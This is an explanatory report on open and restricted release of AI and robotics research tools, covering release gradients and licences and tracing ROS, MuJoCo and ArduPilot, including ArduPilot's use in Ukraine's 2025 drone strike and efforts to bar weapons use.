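# Open and restricted release of AI and robotics research tools

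## What can be released, on what terms, and what each side claims

People who build research tools in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have to decide who gets to use them. Open release lets anyone download, run and change a tool. Restricted release gives access only to chosen users, or only through a service the developer controls. Some developers do neither and keep the tool private. Academic roboticists have faced this choice since 2007, when some began to build shared software for running robots. OpenAI faced it in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. By the summer of 2026, companies and policymakers were arguing in public over whether anyone should be able to download the most capable AI models.

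Developers can release each part of a tool separately, and a licence sets what people may do with the parts they receive. "Open" and "closed" are crude descriptions of these decisions.

### The parts of a tool

A language model's training data is a very large body of text. Training code runs this text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that the model learns. A paper usually describes the method, in varying detail. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts these parts by what outsiders can do with them. With the weights, people can run the model and adapt it. Documentation, test results and details of the data help people judge its risks. The paper, training code, settings and logs help people rebuild it. Developers may hold back the data because of privacy, consent and intellectual property, and the training recipe because of competition and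 fear of misuse.

A robot has more parts, some of them physical. Basic software carries messages between the sensors, the motors and the programs that plan what to do. A simulator lets people try those programs on a virtual robot before they risk breaking a real one. Newer robots may have a robot control model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Engineers train it on movement data, which are recordings of robots doing tasks, often with a person steering. The hardware design includes drawings, circuit layouts and lists of parts. Copying software costs next to nothing, but someone who downloads a hardware design still has to build the machine.

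### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, arranged the release options as a gradient with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, though the developer may announce that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Use limited versions first and fuller ones later, while the developer watches for harm | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
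| Hosted access | Type requests into the developer's app or website | Midjourney |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own programs, sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Study and rebuild the model from its weights, code and data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release fits poorly in this list because it is more a schedule than a kind of access. GPT-2 came out in four sizes over nine months, and today anyone can download it. Schedules can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

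Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate decision. A developer can open an API to the public or only to approved researchers. The second option is a form of structured access, which means letting vetted people use or study a tool under set conditions without handing it over. Limiting access works fairly well while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can close an account. Solaiman thinks it is unreliable for downloadable weights, because approved researchers can pass the files to colleagues.

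A model is usually called closed if its developer doesn't release the weights. ChatGPT therefore runs on closed models even though anyone with an account can use it. Whether a model counts as fully open depends partly on its licence. Solaiman counted BLOOM, a multilingual model built by over a thousand volunteer researchers, as fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put it one step lower because its licence forbids certain uses.

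Many people cannot run a model even if they can download it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta. A compressed version needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000. At its original precision and with the longest inputs it can take, the model needs twelve chips, which cost $300,000, not counting servers and electricity. Using the same model through an API cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input. An ordinary personal computer can run some of the smaller models that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). A closed model with a free chat window may well reach more people than a very large downloadable one, including people who mean harm and have no technical skill.

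### Why open weights are not open source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has a stricter test. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To exercise those freedoms, people need the material a developer would want when changing the system. For ordinary software, that is the source code. For AI, the definition lists the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

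The data requirement is a compromise that lets a system qualify while some of its raw data stay private, because developers cannot always share what they trained on (hospital records, for example). The definition requires a full description of all the data, including any that the developer cannot share. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and labelled them, and what the developer filtered out. The definition also requires lists of the public data and of the data that others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee.

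Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its developer may withhold the training data and code. Users can run the model, pass it on and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Without the training data, they cannot trace a strange answer back to the text that caused it. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James describes research on Olmo, a fully open language model that the research institute Ai2 released with its data, its code and saved copies from intermediate points in training. Researchers put new information into the training data and watched how the model memorised and forgot it, which they could not have done with the finished weights alone.

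The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open source offices, names Llama, Mixtral and Granite among the commercial models that do not meet the definition. Mixtral and Granite both come with an ordinary open source software licence, but a licence on the weights is not enough if the rest of the material is missing.

Some writers prefer to grade openness rather than apply a pass-or-fail test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which parts are available and under what licence. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also favour a graded approach, but acknowledge the objection that it compromises the meaning of "open". The disagreement is partly about purpose, since reproducing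 a model requires the data and the code, while repurposing it, for good or ill, mostly requires the weights, which is why Özcan and colleagues concentrate on weights when they discuss risk.

### Licences

A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, allows almost any use, so a company can improve the code, sell it in a closed product and keep the improvements secret. A share-alike licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), prevents this for products the company distributes by requiring anyone who passes on a modified version to offer it on the same terms. Both kinds are compatible with the Open Source AI Definition. A use-restricting licence is not, because it forbids some applications, and the definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

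Use restrictions are hard to enforce. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but the developer must still find out who broke the terms and be able to take them to court.

### A decision that works in one direction

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take files down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers. But anyone who has saved a copy can keep using it or upload it elsewhere. A company that runs its own model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas people who have built products on an open-weight model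 may never install the corrected version.

A particular worry is that a user who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Safeguards are measures, built into the model or placed around it, that stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Tse and colleagues add that even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident.

For many users, permanence is an advantage. A laboratory with its own copy can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whatever the developer has done since. An unsure developer has a reason to wait, because it can still decide either way later, but the people who would have used the tool go without it in the meantime.

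### Tools without a fixed purpose

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it finds uses across much of the economy, as electricity did. AI models have begun to look like such a technology, and their developers cannot foresee most of what people will do with them. Some of those uses will be harmful. A tool is dual-use if it has both a beneficial use and a harmful or military one. For example, software that finds security flaws helps a system's owner repair them, but also helps an intruder get in. Bengio and colleagues mention Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly foiled a real attack in 2025. An attacker would want a similar agent. A developer that hosts such a tool can monitor what users ask it to do, but cannot monitor requests to a copy on someone else's machine.

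### Credit for sharing, profit from secrecy

Universities and companies approach these decisions differently. The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, argued that scientific findings belong to the community and that discoverers keep only a claim to recognition. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, but neither he nor his heirs could control its use. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm". His example was Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished and whom Aldous Huxley admired but thought selfish.

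Sharing can also serve a scientist's own interest. The economist Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, starts from the difficulty of paying researchers fairly. Hours worked are a poor measure of achievement, so the reward has to depend on results, and mainly on being first. A second paper with the same finding is worth far less than the first, whereas a second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first. Researchers have to publish to prove that they were first. David admits that races for priority discourage cooperation, and that researchers often share raw data grudgingly and document them badly. This is a real weakness for tools, because a scientist can get credit for a paper without ever tidying up the code behind it.

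A company that lives by selling knowledge has to keep others from copying it if it wants to earn anything, because an idea can be copied at almost no cost once it is known. The company can patent the idea, which grants a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the method, or keep it as a trade secret, which loses its value when a rival finds out. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrast scientists, who add to a common stock of knowledge, with technologists, who are concerned with the private income from discoveries. Merton had already called the scientific norm incompatible with treating technology as private property, though he noted that Einstein and others took out patents to keep their work available to the public.

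David thinks society needs both systems, with public money supporting the open one. He also points out that secrecy is imperfect, because a company that demonstrates a result shows its rivals that it is possible, and that alone helps them work out how to achieve it.

### What each side predicts

The arguments for and against open release are largely predictions, and more than one of them can come true of the same tool. Supporters of openness expect the following:

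- Research will go faster, because groups will build on each other's tools and waste less effort on duplicating them.
- Outsiders will check the developer's claims and find errors, biases and security flaws that the developer missed.
- More people will be able to use and adapt the tool, among them speakers of small languages and laboratories that could never afford to train a model.
- New competitors will appear, and a few rich companies will have less power over the market and over the direction of research. Scores of businesses made a version of this argument in 2026.
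- Defenders will get better at protecting their systems, because they can adapt the tool and run it on their own machines without depending on a handful of suppliers.

Supporters of restriction expect other things:

- Some people will use the tool to do harm, out of the developer's sight and with the safeguards gone. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.
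- When a serious danger comes to light after release, the developer will be unable to take the tool back or repair every copy.
- Commercial or foreign rivals will use the tool to catch up, and the developer will lose the advantage that its spending had bought.
- Leading developers, with rivals closer behind them, will hurry their next models and spend less time on testing. Özcan and colleagues saw a catch-up of this kind in the first half of 2025, when open-weight and closed models repeatedly drew level within months.

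## The Robot Operating System and shared tools in academic robotics

In the 1990s and early 2000s, robotics researchers usually began a project by writing supporting software. Someone who wanted to study how a robot should grasp a cup first needed programs to read the robot's cameras, drive its motors and carry data between them. This often took a laboratory a year or two, and the next laboratory repeated the work for a different robot. Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger kept hearing about the problem as they started their doctorates at Stanford. In *The Origin Story of ROS, the Linux of Robotics*, Wyrobek recalls that people who set out to innovate spent 90 percent of their time rewriting existing code and building a prototype to test it on. That figure is an impression from conversations, but other roboticists of the period give similar accounts.

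Before Brian Gerkey led the software work on the Robot Operating System (ROS), he had twice helped write basic software for controlling robots. As a student at Tulane University in the mid-1990s, he worked on a program that managed a robot's sensors and motors and let other programs control them over a network. As a graduate student at the University of Southern California, he needed similar software for different robots, and his group built a system called Player. In an essay for the software company Red Hat, Gerkey describes putting Player online without knowing whether anyone would notice. Other laboratories soon began to use it, and some sent back code for robots that his group did not have.

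Companies had also tried to solve the problem. The Construct's *A History of ROS (Robot Operating System)* mentions URBI, a proprietary system, and Open-R, which Sony built for its 1999 Aibo robot dogs, although a later Aibo runs ROS.

### From a sensor reading to a motor command

Despite its name, ROS is a framework that runs on top of an ordinary operating system, usually Linux. Developers use it to build a robot's software out of many small programs, called nodes, which exchange messages. A node publishes its messages on a named channel, and any other node can subscribe to that channel. Suppose a wheeled robot is driving down a corridor and someone has left a chair in the way:

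1. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in several hundred directions. A driver node, written for that model of scanner, turns the raw signal into a standard message containing the distances in metres, the angles and the time.
2. One node uses the message to mark the chair on a grid of free and occupied squares. Another compares the same distances with a stored map to work out where the robot is.
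3. A planning node combines the grid, the position and the destination, and picks a path around the chair. It publishes a second kind of standard message, which gives a forward speed and a rate of turn.
4. A driver node for the wheels converts those two numbers into a speed for each motor.

The cycle repeats several times a second. The planning node does not depend on who made the scanner or the wheels, so a laboratory that buys a new scanner replaces one driver and keeps the rest. If one laboratory develops a better planner, another with a different robot can try it after adjusting a few settings, such as the robot's width.

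ROS can also record messages and play them back, which lets two groups test rival programs on identical sensor data. Gerkey told the journalist Wade Roush, in *Can Willow Garage's "Linux for Robots" Spur Internet-Scale Growth?* (2012), that the lack of regular comparison was "one of the dirty little secrets of robotics". He said researchers would show a video of a robot doing something impressive, but few people tested their method against another.

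A common format is of little use to a laboratory if nobody else has adopted it, so ROS needed many users early on. Willow Garage spent a lot of money to find them.

### Willow Garage's terms

ROS grew out of a robot project at Stanford, and its developers put the first code online in November 2007. Willow Garage, a private company in Menlo Park, California, planned to use ROS to build a new robot and release all of the robot's software. Scott Hassan, an early Google employee, funded the plan, according to the robotics blog Hizook (2010).

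Gerkey's group had released Player under the GPL, a share-alike licence, a choice he later attributed to their being "idealistic academics". For ROS, he and his colleagues chose the permissive BSD licence because they hoped companies would one day build products on ROS, as Gerkey explained in *Brian Gerkey on "Is open source a good business model for robotics?"* (2013). The BSD licence does not require users to share their improvements, so Willow Garage had to get contributions some other way. Scientific American's *Open-source personal robotics seeks a community to make it affordable* nevertheless reported that users had to share their improvements.

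Willow Garage tried to spread ROS partly by training people. By 2013 it had taken in 140 interns, most of them from leading universities and laboratories, VentureBeat reported. They worked on topics related to their theses, and because the code was open, they could take it with them and continue their work. Richard Mahoney of the research institute SRI International doubted that the interns explained the spread of ROS and gave more credit to its timing and completeness. The interns' experience partly supports his view. In the summer of 2009, even though they worked inside the company, they complained that the public code changed too fast to build on. The software team then focused on stability, automated tests and tutorials, and released version 1.0 in January 2010.

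Willow Garage also offered a robot, the PR2, which had a wheeled base, two arms and a large set of sensors, and cost about $400,000. In January 2010 the company invited research groups to apply for one. The aims in its call for proposals (ISPR Presence News, *Call*, 2010) included a larger open source community and reusable software components. Willow Garage received 78 proposals and chose eleven, one more than planned. Seven of the winners were in the United States, three in Europe and one in Japan. The robots were lent free for two years, though press reports described them as gifts. The company tried to pick the groups that would do most for robotics by contributing to ROS. All eleven later found a way to keep their robots.

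Some of the winning plans relied on several groups having the same robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Willow Garage Giving Away 11 PR2 Robots Worth Over $4 Million* describes a University of Freiburg proposal to teach the robot to tidy up and then reproduce the results at other sites with a PR2. Bosch, the only company among the recipients, promised to lend others a touch-sensitive "skin" for the robot and to extend the ROS libraries it had already released.

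Later in 2010 Willow Garage began selling the PR2 at a list price of $400,000. Groups with a good record of contributing to open source software paid $280,000. According to the company's website, as quoted in Scientific American, staff would look at an applicant's public code, its documentation and tutorials, and whether other people were using it. They would also consider whether the applicant could release the code it wrote with the robot.

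Willow Garage restricted access to its hardware to get more software released openly. It made sharing, an academic norm, a condition of buying a robot at a discount. Laboratories could get $120,000 off for usable, documented code, which earns scientists little credit, but not for a list of publications alone. The company could set this condition because robots were scarce. It could not do the same with ROS, because anyone could copy the software without giving anything back.

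These terms favoured groups that were already well established. An anonymous reader of Hizook complained that Stanford, Tokyo and the others hardly needed more robots, and expected some to "sit in corners" while poorer laboratories made do. Another saw little reason to work with a simulated PR2 if one could never afford a real one. Travis Deyle, a student in a Georgia Tech laboratory that was about to receive a PR2, answered that the software was free to everyone and that his group ran ROS on almost all of its robots, which a colleague said included Roomba vacuum cleaners. The critics were right about the hardware, since only about 50 PR2s existed by 2014, many of them in top laboratories, but they underestimated how widely the software would spread without it.

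Early projects suggested that work went faster on the shared platform. Pieter Abbeel's group at Berkeley got a PR2 to fold fifty towels in a row after two months, and seven Willow Garage engineers took a week to teach one to make difficult pool shots. But few people wanted to maintain the code for such demonstrations, because nobody would pay $400,000 for a robot that played pool. General components such as MoveIt, a library for planning arm movements, lasted longer. MoveIt spread to robots other than the PR2, and its development moved to SRI International after Willow Garage.

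### How widely people use ROS

Users downloaded about 984 million ROS packages in 2025, according to the *2025 ROS Metrics Report* from Open Robotics, the name used by the ROS foundation and its projects. That was 85 percent more than in 2024, even though the count lacks most of July. In October alone, downloads came from about 1.3 million internet addresses. Open Robotics' private list of companies that use ROS had grown to 1,579. More than nine in ten downloads were of ROS 2, a redesigned version that has largely replaced the original.

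Download and IP address counts are an imprecise measure of how many people use ROS. One installation can fetch hundreds of packages, automated systems download the same ones repeatedly, and an IP address does not necessarily correspond to one person. Open Robotics does not track its users and offers the numbers as rough estimates. Academic citations are a clearer sign of use in research, and Open Robotics' *2024 ROS Metrics Report* counted 13,335 for the original ROS paper.

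ROS clearly became a standard tool. It is harder to say how much it sped up robotics as a whole, because there is no comparable field that developed without it. Still, laboratories largely stopped writing their own basic software, though they were free to continue. The open licence cannot fully explain this change, because Player had been free and open years earlier and did not become a standard on the same scale. Willow Garage also paid for tests, tutorials, interns and robots, which few university groups could have afforded.

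### Who paid and who profited

Willow Garage closed by early 2014. Its difficulty was finding buyers for very expensive robots, and charging for ROS would have done little to lower the PR2's price, though critics at the time said that giving the software away was bad for business. The company left eight spin-offs, according to Robohub's *Steve Cousins*, three of them foundations for open software. Google bought two of the others, Industrial Perception and Redwood Robotics, in 2013. Unbounded Robotics, which had shown a one-armed robot priced at $35,000, shut down in 2014, Robohub reported.

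Gerkey founded the Open Source Robotics Foundation in 2012. Willow Garage helped start it, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, then gave it a large grant for the simulation part of a robotics competition. The non-profit foundation held the rights to ROS, while a for-profit subsidiary did paid work for clients and wrote much of the shared code. Open Robotics' *The OSRC Team is Joining Intrinsic* explains that this arrangement was meant to protect the code while letting the engineers earn money.

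In December 2022 the foundation sold the subsidiary's business to Intrinsic, a robot software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Neither side disclosed the price. Gerkey said in IEEE Entrepreneurship's *Brian Gerkey and Wendy Tan White on Intrinsic, Open Robotics, and ROS* that the engineers would move to Intrinsic, while the trademarks, websites and annual conference would stay with the foundation. Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in February 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google brings robotics software company Intrinsic in-house to accelerate physical AI*. Intrinsic told ROS users that it would keep its commitments to them. Gerkey is now Intrinsic's chief technology officer and chairs the board of Open Robotics.

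The foundation needed a new source of income after selling the business that did much of the development. The Open Source Robotics Alliance's *The OSRA explained* (2024) describes the foundation's membership scheme, in which companies pay dues and help govern the software. Paying members elect half the representatives on the main technical committee, and the software projects supply the other half, so that neither group can dictate policy. The Alliance lists Canonical, Intrinsic, Nvidia and Qualcomm as its top-tier members. Dues have since helped fund a $250,000 programme to improve documentation and let ROS packages use libraries written in the programming language Rust.

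Universities supplied many of the first users and much of the early code, but most cannot easily pay such dues. A forum user who raised this in Open Robotics' *Announcing the Open Source Robotics Alliance* was told that a representative of the associate members would speak for academia. Academics can also earn a place on a project's own committee by contributing code, which takes no money but a good deal of time.

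Private wealth and military research money funded ROS, students and company engineers helped build it, and any business could use it for free. Gerkey saw free commercial use as the purpose of the licence. In his 2013 essay he wrote that he had yet to see a successful robotics business whose advantage lay in drivers or developer tools. He argued that companies competed on what their robots did and would all gain from sharing the underlying software. Clearpath Robotics, Rethink Robotics and Yujin Robot were already using ROS in their products, and Bosch and Toyota were using it in research and prototypes. Each company kept something private, such as its application software, hardware designs or changes to the open code.

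Gerkey's argument works best for parts that every robot needs but that don't affect which robot a customer chooses. It is less persuasive for a component that determines what the robot can do, because a company that gives that away may be giving away its product. The argument also doesn't settle who should pay for the shared layer. If every company gains from it whether or not it contributes, each has a reason to let the others pay. The foundation had revenue of $1.94 million in 2023 and spent slightly more, according to ProPublica's *Open Source Robotics Foundation Inc*. That revenue was less than half the value of the eleven robots that Willow Garage lent out in 2010.

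### MuJoCo, from paid licence to open source

The physics simulator MuJoCo began as a commercial product. Contact, such as a foot landing on the floor or fingers closing on a pen, is the hardest thing for a physics simulator to get right. MuJoCo calculates contact forces in a way that always yields a single solution, and it usually runs much faster than real time. Many simulators come from games and films and take shortcuts with the physics. These shortcuts matter when a program learns by trial and error, since it can find a movement that works only because of a flaw in the simulation.

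Roboti developed the physics simulator MuJoCo and sold licences for it, according to The Robot Report. In October 2021, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind bought MuJoCo, which its robotics team already relied on. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) announced in *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* that anyone could now use it free of charge. At first it was available only as a precompiled library, so researchers could run it but could not read or change its code. DeepMind released the full source code in May 2022 under a permissive licence.

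Removing MuJoCo's fee mattered most to groups with little money. TechTalks predicted in *What MuJoCo's acquisition means for DeepMind's AI & robotics research* (2021) that it would help scientists struggling with the cost of robotics research. DeepMind published no figures on how many researchers the fee had kept out, so the size of the gain is unclear. Publishing the source let researchers see exactly how the simulator computed a collision, correct the code, add features and share their versions. Because MuJoCo gives the same output every time from the same starting state, a second group can also rerun a published simulation and look for the cause of an odd result in the physics code.

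*Open-sourcing MuJoCo* (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022) describes the problems DeepMind's engineers saw in other simulators. Commercial simulators were opaque and users could not modify them. Open ones often came from universities, had fewer users and suffered when the students who maintained them graduated. MuJoCo would have open code and the backing of an established company. Researchers got a better-supported tool than most universities could offer, and DeepMind got outside contributions to software it depended on.

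### A few funders, open networks and repeated work

Both tools rely heavily on a few sponsors. ROS has depended in turn on Hassan's fortune, DARPA, Alphabet and a group of corporate members, and MuJoCo's main developers work for DeepMind. If a sponsor lost interest, it could not take back the released code, and others could legally continue developing it, but they would have to find and pay experienced engineers. Open Robotics said in *Announcing the Open Source Robotics Alliance* that it wanted to move away from having "a small number of engineers supporting everything".

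The original ROS was designed for laboratories where everyone on the network trusted everyone else, and it had no built-in check on who was sending a message. An intruder on the network could make a robot move by publishing a command to its wheels. The common format that makes software reusable also makes such an attack easy to repeat on other robots. ROS 2 supports encryption and identity checks, but developers have to switch them on. Users still downloaded 11.6 million packages of the original version in October 2025, months after its official support had ended. Because the code is open, outside companies can maintain it. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, supplies extended security updates for ROS, but owners of old robots do not have to install them.

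The largest contributors to open robotics are now companies that want more people to build on their platforms, including Nvidia and Hugging Face, which have moved into robot learning. Bill Smart, a professor at Oregon State University who took part in early open source robotics, does not think this is necessarily bad, but he wants researchers to be aware of the companies' incentives. The early days differed only in degree, since Willow Garage also hoped that open software would create a market for robots.

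Smart also worries about newcomers from AI who have no background in robotics, some of whom work on problems that the field solved long ago. Smart's example is someone who spends a week teaching a neural network a simple hand movement that a few lines of code based on decades-old methods could produce. Shared software spared researchers from rewriting each other's programs, but they still have to know a solution exists to look for it.

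## ArduPilot and open drone software in war

While laboratories were building ROS, hobbyists were writing shared software for small aircraft. Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, was making a self-flying aircraft from a Lego robot kit when he started DIYDrones.com in May 2007 for people with the same interest. Jordi Muñoz, who had won a contest with a helicopter that flew itself, put the first ArduPilot code online in 2009, and Jason Short rewrote it from scratch that winter. According to ArduPilot's own history, Anderson and Muñoz's company, 3D Robotics, helped fund the developers until March 2016, when it was cutting jobs. The project then formed a non-profit organisation.

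ArduPilot is autopilot software that runs on a small circuit board inside a vehicle. It reads sensors that measure tilt, height and position, and adjusts the motors many times a second. Beginners have trouble keeping a four-rotor drone level in a breeze when they fly it by hand. With ArduPilot, the drone can hover in place, take off and land automatically, follow a route marked on a map, and fly home if it loses the radio signal or its battery runs low. The same code steers planes, boats, submarines and ground vehicles. The ArduPilot project says that more than a million vehicles run the software. Hobbyists are the largest group of users, but surveyors, farmers and rescue teams use it too. University classes can run the real flight code on a simulated drone, where a crash does no damage.

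ArduPilot's developers use version 3 of the GPL, a share-alike licence, and lost some allies over it. In 2016 the platinum members of Dronecode, an industry foundation for drone software, outvoted the silver members and removed all projects under that licence. Gerkey had hoped to attract companies to ROS with a permissive licence. Neither kind of licence restricts use in weapons.

### The strike on Russian air bases

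On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had smuggled into Russia. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, Weaver (2025) concluded from released footage that the drones probably ran ArduPilot, and found nothing to support reports that they chose their own targets. The software seems to have kept the drones steady and on course while people watching through their cameras directed them at the aircraft.

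Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said half were beyond repair. US officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed around 10, according to Air Data News. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counted about a dozen destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported 15 losses confirmed by satellite images. According to NBC News' *Just how much damage did Ukraine do in its 'Spiderweb' drone attack*, NATO estimated that 10 to 13 were destroyed but agreed with Ukraine that around 40 were damaged. The outside estimates of destroyed aircraft are fairly close, and the larger disagreement is about how many were damaged.

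Ukraine also said it had struck 34 percent of Russia's cruise missile carriers. Weaver estimated that Russia had about 100 bombers of the two types before the attack, so the eleven Liang counted would be roughly a tenth.

*How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of each drone at $600 to $1,000. ArduPilot, a free autopilot, helped keep it that low. But the report attributes the attack's success mainly to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics, and the planning took more than 18 months. A government capable of this could probably have bought or written an autopilot if ArduPilot had not existed. Open software saved Ukraine time and money, but it is hard to argue that it made the attack possible.

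ArduPilot's creators were astonished by its use in Ukraine's drone attack. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes a comment that Anderson posted under footage of the attack: "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy." *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) reports that Short wrote he would not have predicted it "in a million years" and had only wanted to make flying robots. Short also wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, more than Ukraine claimed.

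### Soldiers, militants and the same code

The strike made ArduPilot famous, but Betaflight, another open program, is more typical of the drones at the front. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, who studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight widely in drones that crash into their targets. A Swedish master sergeant, writing for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, found that an overwhelming majority of drones on both sides rely on open software such as Betaflight. He counted at least 25 versions modified by Russian groups, about four of which received regular updates during 2025.

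Non-state groups have used such tools for nearly a decade. Righetti and Boulanin cite the Islamic State, which used shop-bought drones and open source software in attacks in the Middle East. Groups like this probably gain more from open tools than armies do, because they can't hire a defence contractor to build a substitute. But since the group could buy its drones commercially, restricting the software alone would not have stopped it from flying them.

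ROS has a military version too, called ROS-M, which helps developers build robots for armed forces.

Righetti and Boulanin caution that military use is not necessarily misuse. These cases all involve dual-use tools, but few readers will judge them alike. Many people consider Ukraine's attack on bombers that launch missiles at its cities legitimate self-defence, but they will view Russia's use of drones in its invasion differently, and terrorist attacks differently again. Whether ROS-M is objectionable depends on what the robots do and who commands them.

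This complicates any attempt to restrain users. A ban on all military use would have applied to Ukraine as much as to Russia, while a ban on misuse alone would require someone to decide which wars and which soldiers are acceptable. ArduPilot's volunteers live in many countries and might not agree. Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, which promotes open technology, told Hamill that open source developers and their licences "make no judgement on who uses the software or what for". She would leave that to lawmakers. Laws can stop a company from exporting to a hostile army, but they can do little to stop militants from downloading a public file.

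### Licences that forbid weapons

A licence that forbade use in weapons would not count as open source, because open-source licences cannot restrict how software is used. The GPL does require an arms maker that sells drones running a modified ArduPilot to offer its buyers the modified source code, which may help the buyers but not the people the drones are aimed at.

Some developers have been willing to give up the open source label. Lin and Moon (2021), in *Can Open Source Licenses Help Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons?*, examined whether a licence could hinder the development of weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They were interested because ordinary export controls work poorly on software, which people can send abroad or alter after a sale. They found no licence aimed at such weapons in use, so they looked at how developers had received three others with ethical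 conditions:

- The Do No Harm License of 2017 never reached a stable version.
- The Anti-996 License of 2019, a protest against illegal working hours, attracted only small projects.
- The Hippocratic License, also from 2019, had around 20 projects.

Lin and Moon identified three obstacles. Many of these licences used vague or very broad terms, it was uncertain whether courts would enforce them, and they lacked support among developers. Lin and Moon thought lawyers could probably solve the first two problems. The third was harder because many developers see political neutrality as part of open source and regard ethical conditions as a threat to it. If few projects adopt such a licence, weapon makers can still use plenty of other software.

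Even a popular licence would deter some users more than others. An arms manufacturer with shareholders and a legal department might avoid code it had no right to use, but the Islamic State would not. A government at war would probably keep flying its drones even if volunteers threatened to sue. Any version that ArduPilot had already released under the GPL would also remain available on the old terms.

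### ArduPilot's code of conduct

ArduPilot's developers cannot control who uses the software, but their code of conduct commits them not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponisation of vehicles that run it (ArduPilot, 2018). They may not modify the code to support weapons, or knowingly design, test or use an armed system that runs it. These rules apply even when they are not acting for the project. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban people who break the rules.

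The code makes no exception for self-defence. A Ukrainian contributor who joined the army and flew an armed ArduPilot drone would break it, though the same person would break no ArduPilot rule if they were only a user.

In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the development team acknowledged that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. He wrote that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses, and that the difference between rescue equipment and a weapon can be small. Another participant was uneasy that features hobbyists enjoyed in harmless games could also be useful to an attacker, and had become selective about whom to help.

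In the forum thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, someone else asked how the software coped with electronic warfare, such as signal jamming. One person gave a general answer about interference and warned that the subject was divisive. Another replied that the project would not discuss military matters. The original poster doubted that Russians would "struggle with the moral dilemma". ArduPilot has since extended the rule to AI coding assistants, instructing them never to generate code that supports weaponisation.

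The code can keep weapon features out of the official version and deny armed groups the help of the people who know the software best. This hinders a small group without good programmers, but it matters less to an army, which can employ its own programmers and keep its changes private. Anyone can still read the documentation and public forum posts.

### The 2022 pledge

Companies that sell robots can refuse a customer, which gives them more control than people who publish code. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software behind them, and not to support others who did. Their open letter, reproduced in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), also committed them to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look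 for technical features that would make misuse harder. They said they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. That exception leaves it unclear whether they would object to an army buying a civilian robot and mounting a rifle on it.

Unlike the other five, Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, could promise only to withhold its own labour and expertise from weapons work, much as ArduPilot's developers had done. Its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* explains that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to limit the use of its technology in weapons.

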